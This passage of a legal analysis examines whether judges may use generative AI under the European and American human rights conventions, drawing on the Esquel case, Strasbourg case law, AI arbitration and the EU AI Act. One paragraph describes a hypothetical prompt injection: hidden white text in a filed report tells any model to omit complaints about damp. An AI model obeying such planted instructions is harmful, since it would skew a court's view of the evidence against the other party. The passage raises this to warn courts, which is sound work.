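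The province's high court had issued rules on AI that April, in *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025). The rules let judges use generative AI for drafting, forbid them to delegate decisions to it, and require a person to validate every output. They also require judges to protect personal data, and Part IV named people in the case.

The chamber's three judges each gave separate reasons. Judge Estefanía thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision. She reasoned that without the prompt he gave the chatbot, neither the parties nor the chamber could trace his thinking, and that the leftover line showed he had not properly checked what he signed. She also held that he had to record his use of AI in the judgment. The guidelines do not expressly require this, but she inferred the duty from their principles of transparency and supervision.

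Judge Zacchino considered whether a member of staff had written the line, but the trial judge had no such assistant and the neutral Spanish was typical of a chatbot. He could not tell whether the model had tidied up the judge's text or devised the legal solution. Removing the citations added to the problem, because readers could no longer check the sources. Judge Dal Verme treated reasons of unknown origin as equivalent to bare assertion. He asked whether the model had information about the defendant's previous conviction, which might have influenced its answer.

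The evidence of delegation was ambiguous. "Re-edited" implies an earlier version, which could have been the judge's own draft or a previous reply from the model. When he announced the verdict, the judge had already said that he had considered both objections and found the evidence valid, which would count in his favour under the Colombian Constitutional Court's approach in T-323. That court had also questioned the judge in its case, whereas the Esquel ruling records no attempt to ask the judge what he had done.

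A footnote in Zacchino's opinion may contain the best evidence against Part IV. Part IV described the footage as presented and played at the trial, but the prosecution had never played it, and the judge had presided over that trial. Human judges make such mistakes too, but this one was in a passage answering objections to the footage.

### What the high court would not look at

The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment. It held that a reviewing court can examine whether the published reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent, but not how the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, and a judge does not have to account for the materials he used or discarded, because having to do so would threaten his independence.

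The high court confirmed that the guidelines bind judges as a duty of office. But under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a breach makes a judgment void only if it substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes the parties concrete harm. The fact that no one could reconstruct how the judge wrote the judgment proved neither. The court still insisted that AI may never decide a case and that human control must be real, critical and complete before the judgment is issued. It sent the case to a newly composed appeal chamber to hear the defendant's original objections, so the conviction was not yet final.

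The high court's view of the guidelines fits Strasbourg case law well. In *Mantovanelli* the Court held that the breach of the French notice rule did not by itself make the trial unfair. Annulling a judgment for every breach of an AI policy would also punish victims and witnesses for a judge's carelessness.

"Concrete harm" is harder to assess, because the high court did not define it. If a defendant has to show that the result would have been different, the requirement conflicts with *Krčmář*, where losing the chance to comment was enough. A defendant may also be harmed by losing one of the two examinations that Argentine law guarantees him, which happens if the trial judge never worked through the objections and the new appeal chamber is the first to do so. Judges Zacchino and Dal Verme both relied on that guarantee, and the high court sent the case back partly on that basis.

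The rule that only the published reasons count is the part most at odds with Strasbourg case law. The reasons in *Cerovšek* were satisfactory as written, but the Court found a violation because they had not come from the judge who convicted. A reviewing court that reads only the published text could not discover such a defect. The high court answered that the reasons belong to the judge who signs them, but this treats the signature as conclusive proof that the reasons came from that judge, which is the point in dispute.

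A government could point out that everyone in the Slovenian case knew who had written the reasons, so the Court did not have to inquire into anyone's deliberations. It could also cite *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), in which a federal judge said during a public deliberation that he had not managed to read the whole file. The Strasbourg Court found no violation because nothing showed that the judges had failed to examine the appeal properly. If that admission was not enough to show a violation, a leftover line that is consistent with mere editing might not be either.

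*Remli v. France* (1996) helps the applicant more. A witness had overheard a juror say that he was a racist, but the French court refused to take formal note of the remark. The Strasbourg Court held that a national court must check its impartiality when a party raises a doubt that is not manifestly without merit, even if the party has not proved bias. Extending that duty from impartiality to authorship would be a modest step. The reviewing court would then have to ask the judge what the chatbot had done, and could still uphold the conviction if the answer was satisfactory.

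### How far the secrecy of deliberation reaches

The high court's statement that judges need not account for their materials is too broad, because the documents the Czech Constitutional Court collected were also materials for its deliberation, and the parties had a right to see them. The Strasbourg Court protects a narrower category from disclosure. In *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013), a lawyer complained that he had not seen the reporting judge's draft decision, which had gone to another member of the Conseil d'État, the public rapporteur. The Court rejected the complaint because the draft was an internal working document, not something a party had submitted to influence the outcome.

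A model's rewording of a judge's paragraph fits easily in that category, but its statement about how long solar panels last does not, because it brings in a fact from outside the case. An outcome proposed by a model lies between the two. It contains no new evidence, and a law clerk's memorandum recommending a result would normally stay secret. But the draft in *Marc-Antoine* came from a judge responsible for the case and stayed inside the court. A judge who types the file into a public chatbot has already shared the deliberation with a private company, so it would be odd to invoke secrecy only against the parties.

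The Convention does not require secret deliberation. The Swiss judge's remark in *Kraska* became known because his court was deliberating in public. But states have good reasons for secrecy. It protects judges from retaliation, lets them change their minds without embarrassment, and allows a panel to argue freely. Any duty to disclose AI use has to leave room for secret deliberation.

### What disclosure, logs or a shifted burden would change

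At present, proof of delegation depends on accidents. Judge Estefanía acknowledged that without the leftover line nobody would have discovered the use of a chatbot. The same is true of the nine Chilean rulings and the draft conviction in Cali. Such accidents expose careless judges, who are not necessarily those who delegate most. Detection software is not a reliable alternative. Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 per cent of essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have changed since, but a score from one would still be weak evidence against a judge.

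A duty to state in the judgment how the judge used AI would compromise the secrecy of deliberation very little. The disclosure in *VP Evans* took only a few paragraphs and revealed nothing about how the judge had weighed the arguments. But such a duty relies on honesty, which current incentives discourage. Colombia's Constitutional Court criticised the judge who had marked every borrowed line. In Chubut, a judge who disclosed nothing may face discipline, but his silence did not affect the validity of his judgment. A disclosure rule will work only if concealing the use of AI has worse consequences than using it.

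Judge Dal Verme quoted a more demanding proposal by two Argentine authors, José Ignacio Pastore and Nicolás Stegmayer. Courts would record in the case file every use of AI, its scope and whether a person had validated the result. If the record included the judge's questions, it would seriously weaken the secrecy of deliberation. A judge may ask for the strongest argument that a witness is lying in order to test a suspicion, and the losing party would present the question as proof of bias. Some judges would avoid the record by using AI on their own phones.

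A sealed log would be a better compromise. The court's system would store the questions, replies, times and model versions, and nobody could open them without a concrete sign of delegation, such as an invented precedent or a phrase left over from the model's reply. Requests to open the log could follow *Yalçınkaya*, under which a court should control a state's decision to withhold evidence, and the defence should know the reasons and be able to respond. An independent judge could likewise read the log, disclose any new facts it contains, and report whether the trial judge had formed a view before the model offered one. The court's own president should have no access, for the reasons that led the Strasbourg Court to examine the president's powers in *Parlov-Tkalčić*.

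Logs would also make it fairer to shift the burden of proof. The Strasbourg Court normally assumes public authorities act in good faith, but makes exceptions. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), it required the state to explain a death in custody because the authorities alone knew what had happened. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), according to the Court's registry, the government lost because it could not rebut a presumption that an identity check had been discriminatory. A judge's exchange with a chatbot is likewise known only to the judge and the company that runs it. However, the Court has not applied these exceptions to the way judges reach decisions, and the stakes in a custody death are far higher.

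Under a shifted burden, once a concrete sign of delegation appeared, the state would have to show that the judge had done the reasoning. Without logs, this would be harsh on an honest judge who had kept no drafts, and would lead to unnecessary retrials. The Esquel annulment would have put the burglary victims through a second trial, at which the chamber had barred the prosecution from playing the footage. A log, or even a letter asking the judge for his earlier draft of Part IV, might have settled the matter without a retrial.

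## AI decisions with a right of appeal, and consent to an AI decision-maker

Logs and a shifted burden of proof matter when a judge was supposed to decide a case but may not have. A state could avoid that problem by announcing that software makes the decision. Even if an AI cannot be a tribunal, the state could argue that anyone who disagrees can take the decision to a real tribunal, or that the parties agreed to do without one. Neither argument is new, because officials, professional bodies and private arbitrators have long decided matters that a court could have decided.

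### Decisions that a court can take again

In *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), two doctors complained about disciplinary proceedings within the Belgian medical association. The Strasbourg Court held that such a body must either meet the requirements of Article 6 or be subject to later review by a court with full jurisdiction over the facts and the law. The Court had explained in an earlier case that flexibility and efficiency can justify letting such a body decide first.

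A year later, *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984) applied the same idea to punishment. The authorities in Heilbronn had fined Öztürk 60 marks for an accident caused by careless driving. The Court treated the offence as criminal, although Germany no longer did, because the rule applied to every road user and the fine was meant to punish and deter. German authorities were issuing about five million of these fines a year. The Court nevertheless accepted that, given the number of minor offences, administrative authorities may punish them if the person can take the decision to a tribunal that meets Article 6.

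This reasoning does not require a human official to make the first decision. Speed cameras linked to vehicle registers already issue fines with almost no human involvement, and the motorist's protection is a court that decides the case afresh. The principle also applies well beyond traffic cases. In *A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the Court accepted a six-million-euro fine from a competition authority because the national courts could review it fully.

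### How much the court must be able to re-examine

Courts reviewing administrative decisions often cannot decide the whole case again. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a council had ordered Bryan to demolish two buildings that looked like houses rather than barns. The planning inspector who heard his appeal was not independent, because a minister could take the case away from him at any time. The High Court could correct errors of law and irrational findings but could not substitute its own view of the merits. The Strasbourg Court found no violation because the inspector had followed an almost judicial procedure, Bryan had dropped his challenge to the facts, and the remaining dispute was mostly about planning policy.

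*Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) had the opposite outcome. A woman had claimed housing benefit late and had to show good cause. A board of five councillors, from the council that would have paid part of the benefit, rejected her explanation. The High Court could not rehear her evidence, so no independent tribunal ever decided this simple question of fact.

Most automated decisions about individuals would raise questions like the one in *Tsfayo*. If a model refuses a benefit because it concludes that the claimant lives with a partner, a court that may only ask whether this conclusion was irrational leaves the decisive finding to the software. In *Bryan*, the Court gave the government leeway for policy choices as well as expertise. A government could argue that a model has specialist expertise, but nobody has elected the model or can question it in parliament.

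In *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018), the Grand Chamber held that whether a review is sufficient depends on the subject of the decision, the procedure that led to it, and what the parties disagree about. The applicant was a judge whom Portugal's judicial council had disciplined, partly for allegedly calling an inspector a liar. The Supreme Court could not make its own findings of fact and refused her a public hearing, and the Grand Chamber found a violation. An order that a program generates without hearing anyone is weak on procedure, so the reviewing court has to review it more thoroughly.

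The Grand Chamber also repeated that a court of first and only instance must normally hold an oral hearing. If the AI is not a tribunal, the reviewing court will often be the first and only instance, at least where there is no further appeal on the facts. Many disputes about documents or technical points fall within the exceptions, but a claimant whose honesty is in question would usually be entitled to a hearing. These hearings would reduce the savings that led the state to automate.

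Reading the software's reasons carefully is no substitute for this kind of review. Moses J, an English judge, said of boards like the one in *Tsfayo* that a link between the fact-finder and one party can influence findings in ways that clear and cogent reasons do not reveal. The same is true of a model that a council has configured to assess claims against itself.

### Why an appeal does not rescue an automated court judgment

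Albert De Cubber was the main defendant in a 1979 trial in Oudenaarde, Belgium, over several hundred alleged offences. One of the three judges had previously investigated the case and issued a warrant for his arrest. De Cubber appealed, and the court in Ghent, whose impartiality nobody questioned, reduced his main sentence from five years to three. Belgium argued that the appeal was enough under *Albert and Le Compte* because the Ghent court had full jurisdiction.

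In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that the existence of an appeal court does not excuse a first-instance court from meeting the requirements of Article 6. Article 6 primarily concerns courts of first instance and does not require states to have appeal courts at all. When states do create several levels of courts, they do so to strengthen protection. The cases about doctors and traffic fines concerned bodies outside the ordinary court system, whereas Oudenaarde's criminal court was a court in every sense.

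Belgium also argued that its courts were overworked. The caseload of its smaller courts had more than doubled since 1970 without any new judges, and Oudenaarde had only six or seven judges regularly attending. The Court replied that states must organise their legal systems to comply with Article 6. A government that defended AI judgments by pointing to its backlog would probably get the same answer.

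An appeal court can sometimes repair a defect in the trial. The Ghent appeal court had not done so here, because the defect lay in the composition of the first court and it had not quashed the judgment on that ground. An AI judgment would have the same kind of defect, so an appeal court would have to annul it, as with the irregular appointments in *Ástráðsson*.

The same software could therefore be lawful in a benefits office and unlawful in a court, even if both decisions led to the same full rehearing. There is a reason for this seemingly formalistic distinction. Someone who receives an order from an agency can still go to an independent court, while someone who loses in court has already used that chance and usually faces deadlines, fees and limits on new evidence when appealing.

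The distinction also gives states a motive to relabel court work. A parliament could move unpaid invoices and tenancy disputes from the courts to a "claims agency" that runs on AI. In *Öztürk*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a national label does not settle whether Article 6 applies, and in *De Cubber* it warned against reducing the article's requirements in its "traditional and natural sphere of application". Contract disputes between private parties are at the core of that sphere, but neither judgment states how far a government may go in moving them out of the courts.

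### Payment orders

Germany's machine-processed payment orders probably do not conflict with *De Cubber*, because the debtor can contest the claim in ordinary proceedings. A creditor files a claim, a computer checks that the form is complete, and the court sends an order stating that it has not examined whether the money is owed. The debtor can object within two weeks without giving reasons. If either side then wants to continue, the case goes to ordinary proceedings, where the creditor has to prove the claim. The European order for payment, used for cross-border claims within the EU, works in much the same way. Its rules expressly allow an automated check and give the debtor thirty days to object.

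These orders survive because the software does not resolve a dispute. An objection stops the order, whereas an appeal leaves a judgment in place and requires the loser to show what is wrong with it. A state could use the same design for small contested claims by having an AI model propose a result that lapses if either party objects before a deadline.

### Full review of convictions in the Americas

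The American Convention makes it harder for a state to rely on later review, because Article 8(1) applies to administrative bodies as well as courts. In *Claude Reyes et al. v. Chile* (2006), the Inter-American Court found that a foreign investment committee had itself breached the article by refusing information without written reasons. An automated refusal without reasons could therefore be a violation from the day the agency issued it.

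The right of appeal in Article 8(2)(h) requires more for convictions. The journalist in *Herrera Ulloa* could challenge his conviction only through cassation, a limited review that did not reopen the whole case. In 2004 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a higher court must be able to review the entire decision, and that complicated formalities must not make the appeal illusory. Costa Rica had to annul the conviction and change its appeal system. The Court was still monitoring the change to the appeal system in its compliance order in *Herrera Ulloa v. Costa Rica* (2009). It eventually closed the case because a new appeal allowed judges to weigh every issue debated at trial.

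This appeal cannot replace a trial by a competent tribunal. If software convicted a defendant and a human court then reheard the whole case, the rehearing would be the defendant's first trial, and the defendant would still be owed an appeal. Article 8(2)(h) has no exception for minor offences, whereas the European protocol that grants criminal appeals lets states make one.

### The errors that nobody challenges

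A right to a full rehearing protects only those who use it. In a hypothetical example, an agency issues 10,000 automated orders, of which 3 per cent, or 300, are wrong. If one in five of the people wronged objects and the court corrects all 60 of those errors, 240 remain. If half object, 150 remain.

The agency may not notice how many of its orders are wrong. If 5 per cent of the people with correct orders also object, the court receives 545 objections and upholds 60. The agency can then truthfully report that courts overturned only 0.6 per cent of its orders, although the real error rate is five times that. Human decision-makers err too, as the Californian audit of default judgments showed, and many of their mistakes also go unchallenged. The example is therefore a stronger argument for measuring both human and machine errors than for rejecting machine decisions.

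Errors can also persist after successful challenges. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used crude income averaging rather than machine learning, began demanding repayments from welfare recipients in 2015. A tribunal member began setting such debts aside in 2017 because they had no legal basis. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme and did not agree to refund about 470,000 debts until 2020.

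The Strasbourg Court does not treat low use of a right of appeal as a violation in itself. In *Öztürk* it did not ask how many of the five million people fined ever went to court, and a person who never objects will normally fail in Strasbourg for not having used domestic remedies. The reason people do not appeal matters more. In *Airey v. Ireland* (1979), a woman could in theory ask the High Court for a separation but could not afford a lawyer. The Court found a violation because rights must be practical and effective. If people ignore a wrong parking fine because it is small, the remedy still works. The position is different if the order gives no reasons, the deadline is a few days, or the fee exceeds the sum in dispute. Öztürk won his case over an interpreter's bill of 63.90 marks, which was more than his fine.

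EU law goes further. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice considered a Spanish payment order procedure in which judges examined unfair contract terms only if the consumer objected. It held that this made protection against such terms ineffective, because there was a significant risk that the short deadline, the cost or ignorance of their rights would keep consumers from objecting. An applicant in Strasbourg could cite this reasoning, though it rests on consumer legislation, not Article 6.

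A state's best evidence would come from its own checks. In the example above, a human review of 500 randomly chosen orders that nobody had challenged would find about 13 wrong ones. The agency could then trace the cause and correct the other orders it affected.

### Agreeing to do without a court

People may give up the right to a court, and commercial parties routinely do so by agreeing to arbitration. According to *Article 6 (civil) Arbitration* (2025), a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, the agreement must be free, lawful and unequivocal. Where the law imposes arbitration, the arbitrators must meet the requirements of Article 6. The guide does not discuss AI, but it is fairly clear how each condition would apply to it.

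Consent must come from the person who will be bound by the decision. In *Suda v. the Czech Republic* (2010), a company and its main shareholder agreed to send certain disputes to arbitration, and the agreement bound a minority shareholder who had never accepted it. The Court found a violation. On this reasoning, a landlords' association and a tenants' association could not commit individual tenants to an AI arbitrator.

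Consent is not free if refusing would do a person too much harm. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had accepted arbitration by the Court of Arbitration for Sport because she could not otherwise compete professionally. The European Court of Human Rights treated this as compulsory arbitration, although no law imposed it. It accepted that the sports court was independent, but found a violation because she had been refused a public hearing. An employee who must accept AI arbitration because every employer in the field demands it would be in a similar position. A shopper who could easily buy elsewhere would have a weaker argument that their consent was not free.

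People also have to know what they are giving up. In *Pfeifer and Plankl v. Austria* (1992), a presiding judge told an accused man, without his lawyer present, that two judges on the bench were legally disqualified, and the man agreed to let them sit. The Court did not accept the waiver, because a layman could not appreciate all its implications. A party who ticks a box that reads "I agree to an automated decision" would be no better informed. A fair notice would at least have to explain how often the system is wrong in such cases and what a party can do about an error.

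Parties who agree to arbitration do not waive all their other rights. In *Beg S.p.a. v. Italy* (2021), an arbitrator had held a senior post with the other side's parent company, and the Court found that Beg had not unequivocally given up its right to an impartial arbitrator. Likewise, parties who accept an AI arbitrator do not accept a bias they do not know about. But if they learn of one and continue without objecting, the Court is likely to find that they have waived the objection, as it did with an arbitrator in *Suovaniemi and Others v. Finland* (1999).

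### Arbitration by AI

The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that can be decided on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. The system summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it.

Construction companies that choose an AI arbitrator for a particular dispute, on legal advice, probably meet all the European conditions. The United States is not a party to either treaty, but the question could reach the European Court of Human Rights if the winner enforced an award in a European state. Switzerland similarly became responsible for the sports arbitrations because its supreme court had upheld them.

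The companies have agreed to an AI draft and a human review. If the reviewer signs without reading the draft, the companies have received less than they agreed to, and their consent cannot be used to defend the award. In a related complaint in 2025, the consumer John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of the games company Valve, alleging that the human arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT to write it. Whether or not the allegation is true, a party who consents to arbitration by a person has not consented to arbitration by an undisclosed AI.

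Arbitration by software alone would be unlawful in some countries. French law on domestic arbitration and Dutch law both require an arbitrator to be a natural person. In the EU, an arbitration clause that a consumer signed before the dispute arose generally cannot stop the consumer from going to court, so standard terms usually cannot bind consumers to AI arbitration.

### Small claims and the "robot judges"

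No European country appears to let software decide contested claims in its courts. The idea of an Estonian "robot judge" came from media speculation in 2019, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, a study of AI in European justice. The Estonian government said it was only exploring digital tools to make courts more efficient. The same study describes an online trial in China in which a human judge, helped by AI summaries and suggested precedents, gave a verdict within minutes. China's Supreme People's Court directed in 2022 that AI must not decide cases in place of judges.

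According to *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, Lithuania's constitution reserves the administration of justice to judges, and the Council of the European Union concluded in October 2020 that a human being must always make court decisions. The Council made no exception for parties who consent to an AI decision-maker, although its conclusions are not binding.

It is unsettled whether litigants could validly consent to an AI judgment if a state offered one as an option. The registry notes that *Beg* dealt with waiver in arbitration and did not decide whether parties can give up an impartial judge in ordinary court proceedings. The main attraction would probably be speed, with a judgment next week instead of a hearing in three years. Such an advantage does not necessarily make consent involuntary. In *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia* (2014), the Court accepted a plea bargain, in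 which a defendant gives up a full trial for a lighter sentence, provided that he understood the consequences, chose freely and had a judge review the deal. But Article 6 already entitles litigants to a judgment within a reasonable time. A state that let its courts fall three years behind and then offered faster AI judgments would be relying on consent that its own breach had helped to produce.

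## Which uses of AI the two conventions permit

Few courts will ask litigants to accept an AI decision-maker. Far more often, a human judge will hear the case and use AI for part of the work, and whether that is lawful depends on which part. An invented case helps show the differences between the six uses, which range from clerical work to a judgment without a judge.

### A tenant, a landlord and a damp wall

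A tenant pays 900 euros a month for a flat whose bedroom was damp from November to March. The law reduces her rent by 30 per cent, or 270 euros, from the day she reported the problem. She says she told the caretaker on 1 November, and a neighbour testifies that she overheard them. The caretaker testifies that he knew nothing about it before the tenant's letter of 1 February. If the judge, who sits alone, believes the neighbour, the tenant gets five months' reduction, or 1,350 euros. Otherwise she gets two months' reduction, or 540 euros. The file contains several hundred messages, including one of 5 November in which the caretaker mentions "the wall in 4B" to the landlord without saying what was wrong with it.

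The fair-trial articles of both conventions apply to this claim because it concerns a civil right. Neither international court has ruled on AI in judging, so the law is settled only where an existing ruling covers what the judge did, whatever tool she used. On other points, there is at best a strong analogy to an existing ruling, and some questions are open.

### Transcripts, research and summaries

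If software transcribes the hearing, the transcript must be accurate for the hearing to be fair. Suppose the caretaker says he "never heard about it in November" and the software drops the "never". The judge, who was listening, will probably notice, but an appeal judge who has only the text may not. The court therefore has to keep the recording and let both sides correct the transcript. If the neighbour testifies in another language, a human interpreter should check any machine translation, since one wrong date could decide the case. With those checks a violation is very unlikely, because the software does much the same work as a stenographer or interpreter.

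A summary of the file affects the parties' right to have the court examine their submissions. If the model leaves out the message of 5 November, the judge may never consider it. Like a judge who relies on clerks, she does not have to read every message, but she must open the documents each side relies on, search for anything else from the days around 1 November, and open every precedent the model cites. If the lawyer argued that the message proved the tenant's case and the judgment never mentions it, *Ruiz Torija* comes close to settling the matter in the tenant's favour.

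A party can also tamper with a summary. The landlord could file a report with white text on a white background that instructs any model to leave out complaints about damp. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) warns courts about such hidden instructions in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Judges in Quebec received similar advice in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the province's courts adopted jointly in August 2026. Neither international court has dealt with hidden instructions. They would give one side an advantage that the other could not see or answer, which the principle of equality of arms exists to prevent.

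If the judge asks a model whether that November was unusually wet, and it finds weather records online that are not in the file, *Krčmář* requires her to show the parties those records before she relies on them.

### Writing up a decision already made

After the hearing, the judge believes the neighbour and notes two reasons. The neighbour remembered the date because it was her daughter's birthday, and the message of 5 November shows that the caretaker already knew about a wall. The judge gives her notes to a model and asks it to write the judgment.

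When a judge has a model draft her reasons, the duty to give reasons is at stake. *Iancu* is a strong analogy in her favour, because the assistant who drafted the reasons in that case knew why the judges had decided as they did. She has to compare the draft with her notes sentence by sentence. The model may have added that the caretaker "appeared evasive", because judgments often contain such phrases, and she must delete this unless she saw it herself. If the model added a ground she had not thought of, she can adopt it after checking the evidence for it, as judges adopt good points from lawyers and clerks. If she needs that ground because her own look weak on paper, she should reconsider the result.

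Now suppose the judge instead announces at the end of the hearing that the tenant has won, then asks a model to justify the decision. The draft says that the neighbour has no stake in the dispute, whereas the caretaker works for the landlord. That is a sensible reason to believe the neighbour, but it was not the judge's reason. *Cerovšek*, the Slovenian timber case, suggests a violation. The question is still open for civil claims, and in a dispute over 810 euros the Strasbourg Court might accept reasons that the judge read and adopted as her own. The analogy is strong for a criminal conviction, and a judge should not take the risk there.

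A workable rule is that the judge should be able to explain the point that decides the case without the draft, here why she accepted 1 November as the date. A model can write the rest, such as the history of the proceedings, the rule on rent reductions and the calculation, if she checks it. Quebec's guidelines are similar but stricter. They let a judge use AI to restate what a witness said and in what order, but the judge must personally decide what is relevant or credible.

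In October 2025, Quebec's Superior Court let some 20 judges use AI for research, translations and draft judgments (Millán, 2025, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*). In 2026 the same court set aside a labour arbitrator's decision because AI had helped to write the reasons. The court mentioned the dangers of invented references and of a rigid programmed logic that does not suit the exercise of discretion (Blake, 2026, *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*). Invented references are a real danger, but careful checking can remove it. Rigid logic is more typical of older software than of language models, whose answers can change with the wording of a question. The objection to rigid logic is also to letting the model decide, which a judge who supplies her own grounds has not done.

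A model could be more useful at this stage checking the judge's reasons than writing them. Once she has written them, it could compare them with the file and list the factual questions she has not addressed. In the tenant's case, it might flag that her reasons omit the surveyor's report. She would still have to answer any question it lists herself, and the tenant would be less likely to need to rely on *Ruiz Torija*.

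### Asking the model before deciding

If the judge uses the model before she has made up her mind, whether the conventions permit it depends on what she asks for. Asking for every message that mentions the wall, or every point on which the caretaker's testimony differs from his messages, is close to a search. She can check each item against the file in minutes, and she still has to decide for herself whom to believe. Both conventions should allow this, as long as she also looks for contradictions in the neighbour's testimony.

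It is much riskier for a judge to ask a model which witness is more credible. *Cutean* and the other rulings on immediacy concern criminal trials, and many countries let civil courts decide on paper, so the current immediacy rule would probably not prevent this in a civil case. But the model's answer adds no evidence, because it is based only on a transcript and on which story is more typical. If the judge adopts the answer without giving her own grounds, *Terra Woningen* is a strong analogy for finding a violation, because she has left the decisive fact unexamined. If she has formed her own view and uses the answer to test it, a violation is unlikely.

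The hardest question is whether a judge may ask for a proposed outcome. A model might read the file and recommend 1,350 euros, with reasons. Some law clerks' memoranda also recommend a result, and *Chevrol* lets a court consult others if it examines the answer critically. However, the parties know that clerks exist but may not know that the judge consulted a model. Automation bias may also keep the judge from looking for reasons to depart from the model's recommendation.

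The European Court of Human Rights would probably hold that an AI system's proposal does not by itself breach Article 6, and that an applicant can win only with evidence that the judge never examined the decisive point. The Inter-American Court could be stricter, because it often relies on non-binding international standards when it interprets the American Convention, and the standards on AI in courts consistently bar judges from delegating the assessment of evidence. These are predictions, and the question is open in both systems.

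A careful judge can reduce the risk considerably. She should wait until the witnesses and closing arguments are finished before consulting the tool, because a result drafted earlier can make her appear partial, as happened in Cali. She should also write down her provisional view and reasons first. Quebec's guidelines include an optional checklist that covers whether the judge did this and kept a record of it. She could also ask the model for the best case on each side, so that she has arguments to weigh rather than a result to approve.

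Whether a use of AI is permitted also depends on the stakes. If the same judge were deciding whether to imprison the caretaker for perjury, the rules on immediacy would apply in full, and using a model to assess his honesty would be very hard to defend. CEPEJ advises courts to limit generative AI to technical support in cases that involve detention, minors or fundamental rights.

### Signing the model's judgment, or having no judge

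If the judge uploads the file, receives a judgment awarding 540 euros, reads it once and signs it, the tenant can invoke the right to a tribunal that examines the facts itself. *Terra Woningen* and *Chevrol* are strong analogies. To respect that right, the judge would have to return to the question of what happened on 1 November, not just read the generated judgment more closely, and she would then be deciding the case herself.

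The tenant would probably have more difficulty with proof than with the law. If the judgment ignores the message of 5 November although her lawyer relied on it, she should first complain about the missing reason, because that complaint requires no evidence of how the judge worked. A complaint about delegation would need a log, an admission or a leftover line in the judgment like the one in Esquel.

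If software decides the claim with no judge, whether the conventions permit it depends on whether a statute allows it. Without a statute, it would almost certainly violate the European Convention, given rulings such as *Ezgeta* on cases decided by people without legal authority, and the system would not be "competent" under the American Convention either. With a careful statute, the question is open, but a violation is likely. Under *Ástráðsson*, judges are expected to have moral integrity, and here nobody would have heard the neighbour. Under *De Cubber*, a right of appeal would not cure the violation if the system acted as a court. The conventions would permit software to issue a proposal that lapses on objection, like a German payment order.

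### What the EU regulates

Many governments and judicial bodies have adopted rules on AI in courts. None binds the two international courts, though both may consult them. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act, which regulates the tools and leaves judges' conduct largely to other law. Its Annex III lists as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. These systems may still be sold and used, but their makers and users have duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Recital 61, in the preamble, excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does only a narrow procedural task, prepares for an assessment, improves work a person has finished, or detects patterns in earlier decisions. The exemption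 never applies to a system that profiles people.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these provisions to courts. In the tenant's case, transcription, a plain keyword search and a chronology of events would fall outside the high-risk list. Software that polishes the style of the finished judgment and the checker that looks for unanswered factual questions would be exempt. A tool that chooses precedents by analysing the facts of her case, or one that drafts the reasons, would be high-risk. Having the judge approve every draft would not change this, because the classification depends on the tool's purpose. The Commission also assesses linked components as one system, so a developer cannot avoid the duties by splitting a drafting tool into modules that look harmless separately.

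The Act's dependence on purpose leaves a gap, because the maker defines what a system is for, and a company that sells a general chatbot may never have intended it for courts. The Act can treat someone who puts a general system to a high-risk use as its provider, with all a provider's duties, but it is uncertain whether anyone would apply this rule to a single judge using a chatbot. The nine Chilean rulings and the Esquel judgment would probably have fallen into the same gap in Europe.

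The duties have also not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the systems listed in Annex III. Systems for public authorities already in use by then have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply. One of the delayed duties is to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them.

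### Where other rules draw the line

Spain's rules depend mainly on where the tool comes from and whether the judge reviews its output. *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), issued by Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, lets judges use only officially supplied systems in their cases. They may use other tools to study public sources but may never enter case data in them. Judges may not delegate decisions, the assessment of evidence or the interpretation of law. They may use an official system to draft a judgment, but only if the draft is generated when the judge wants it, the judge can change all of it, and the judge reviews it completely and critically.

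The permission and the ban are hard to reconcile. A draft generated from the tenant's file before the judge has decided must favour one witness over the other, so it contains an assessment of the evidence. Whether the judge has delegated that assessment depends entirely on how well she reviews the draft, which the instruction cannot guarantee. A disciplinary case in 2026 suggests that the council reads the ban narrowly. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), a provincial court judge uploaded the whole file to ChatGPT and forgot to delete his questions from the ruling. ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the official in charge of the case proposed a fifteen-day suspension, among other penalties, for using AI as a partial substitute for judging. The disciplinary committee rejected the suspension because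 it considered that the AI had supported the judge. The council fined him.

Quebec's guidelines are recommendations that vary by task. They firmly advise against using generative AI to assess evidence, determine the outcome or write analytical reasons. A judge may consider using AI for administrative tasks, a chronology of facts she has already identified, or a purely descriptive summary. Even for these tasks, under the guidelines, judges should not give a tool draft judgments or notes on a pending case. For now, the guidelines also advise against submitting recordings to transcription tools, because none has passed an institutional evaluation.

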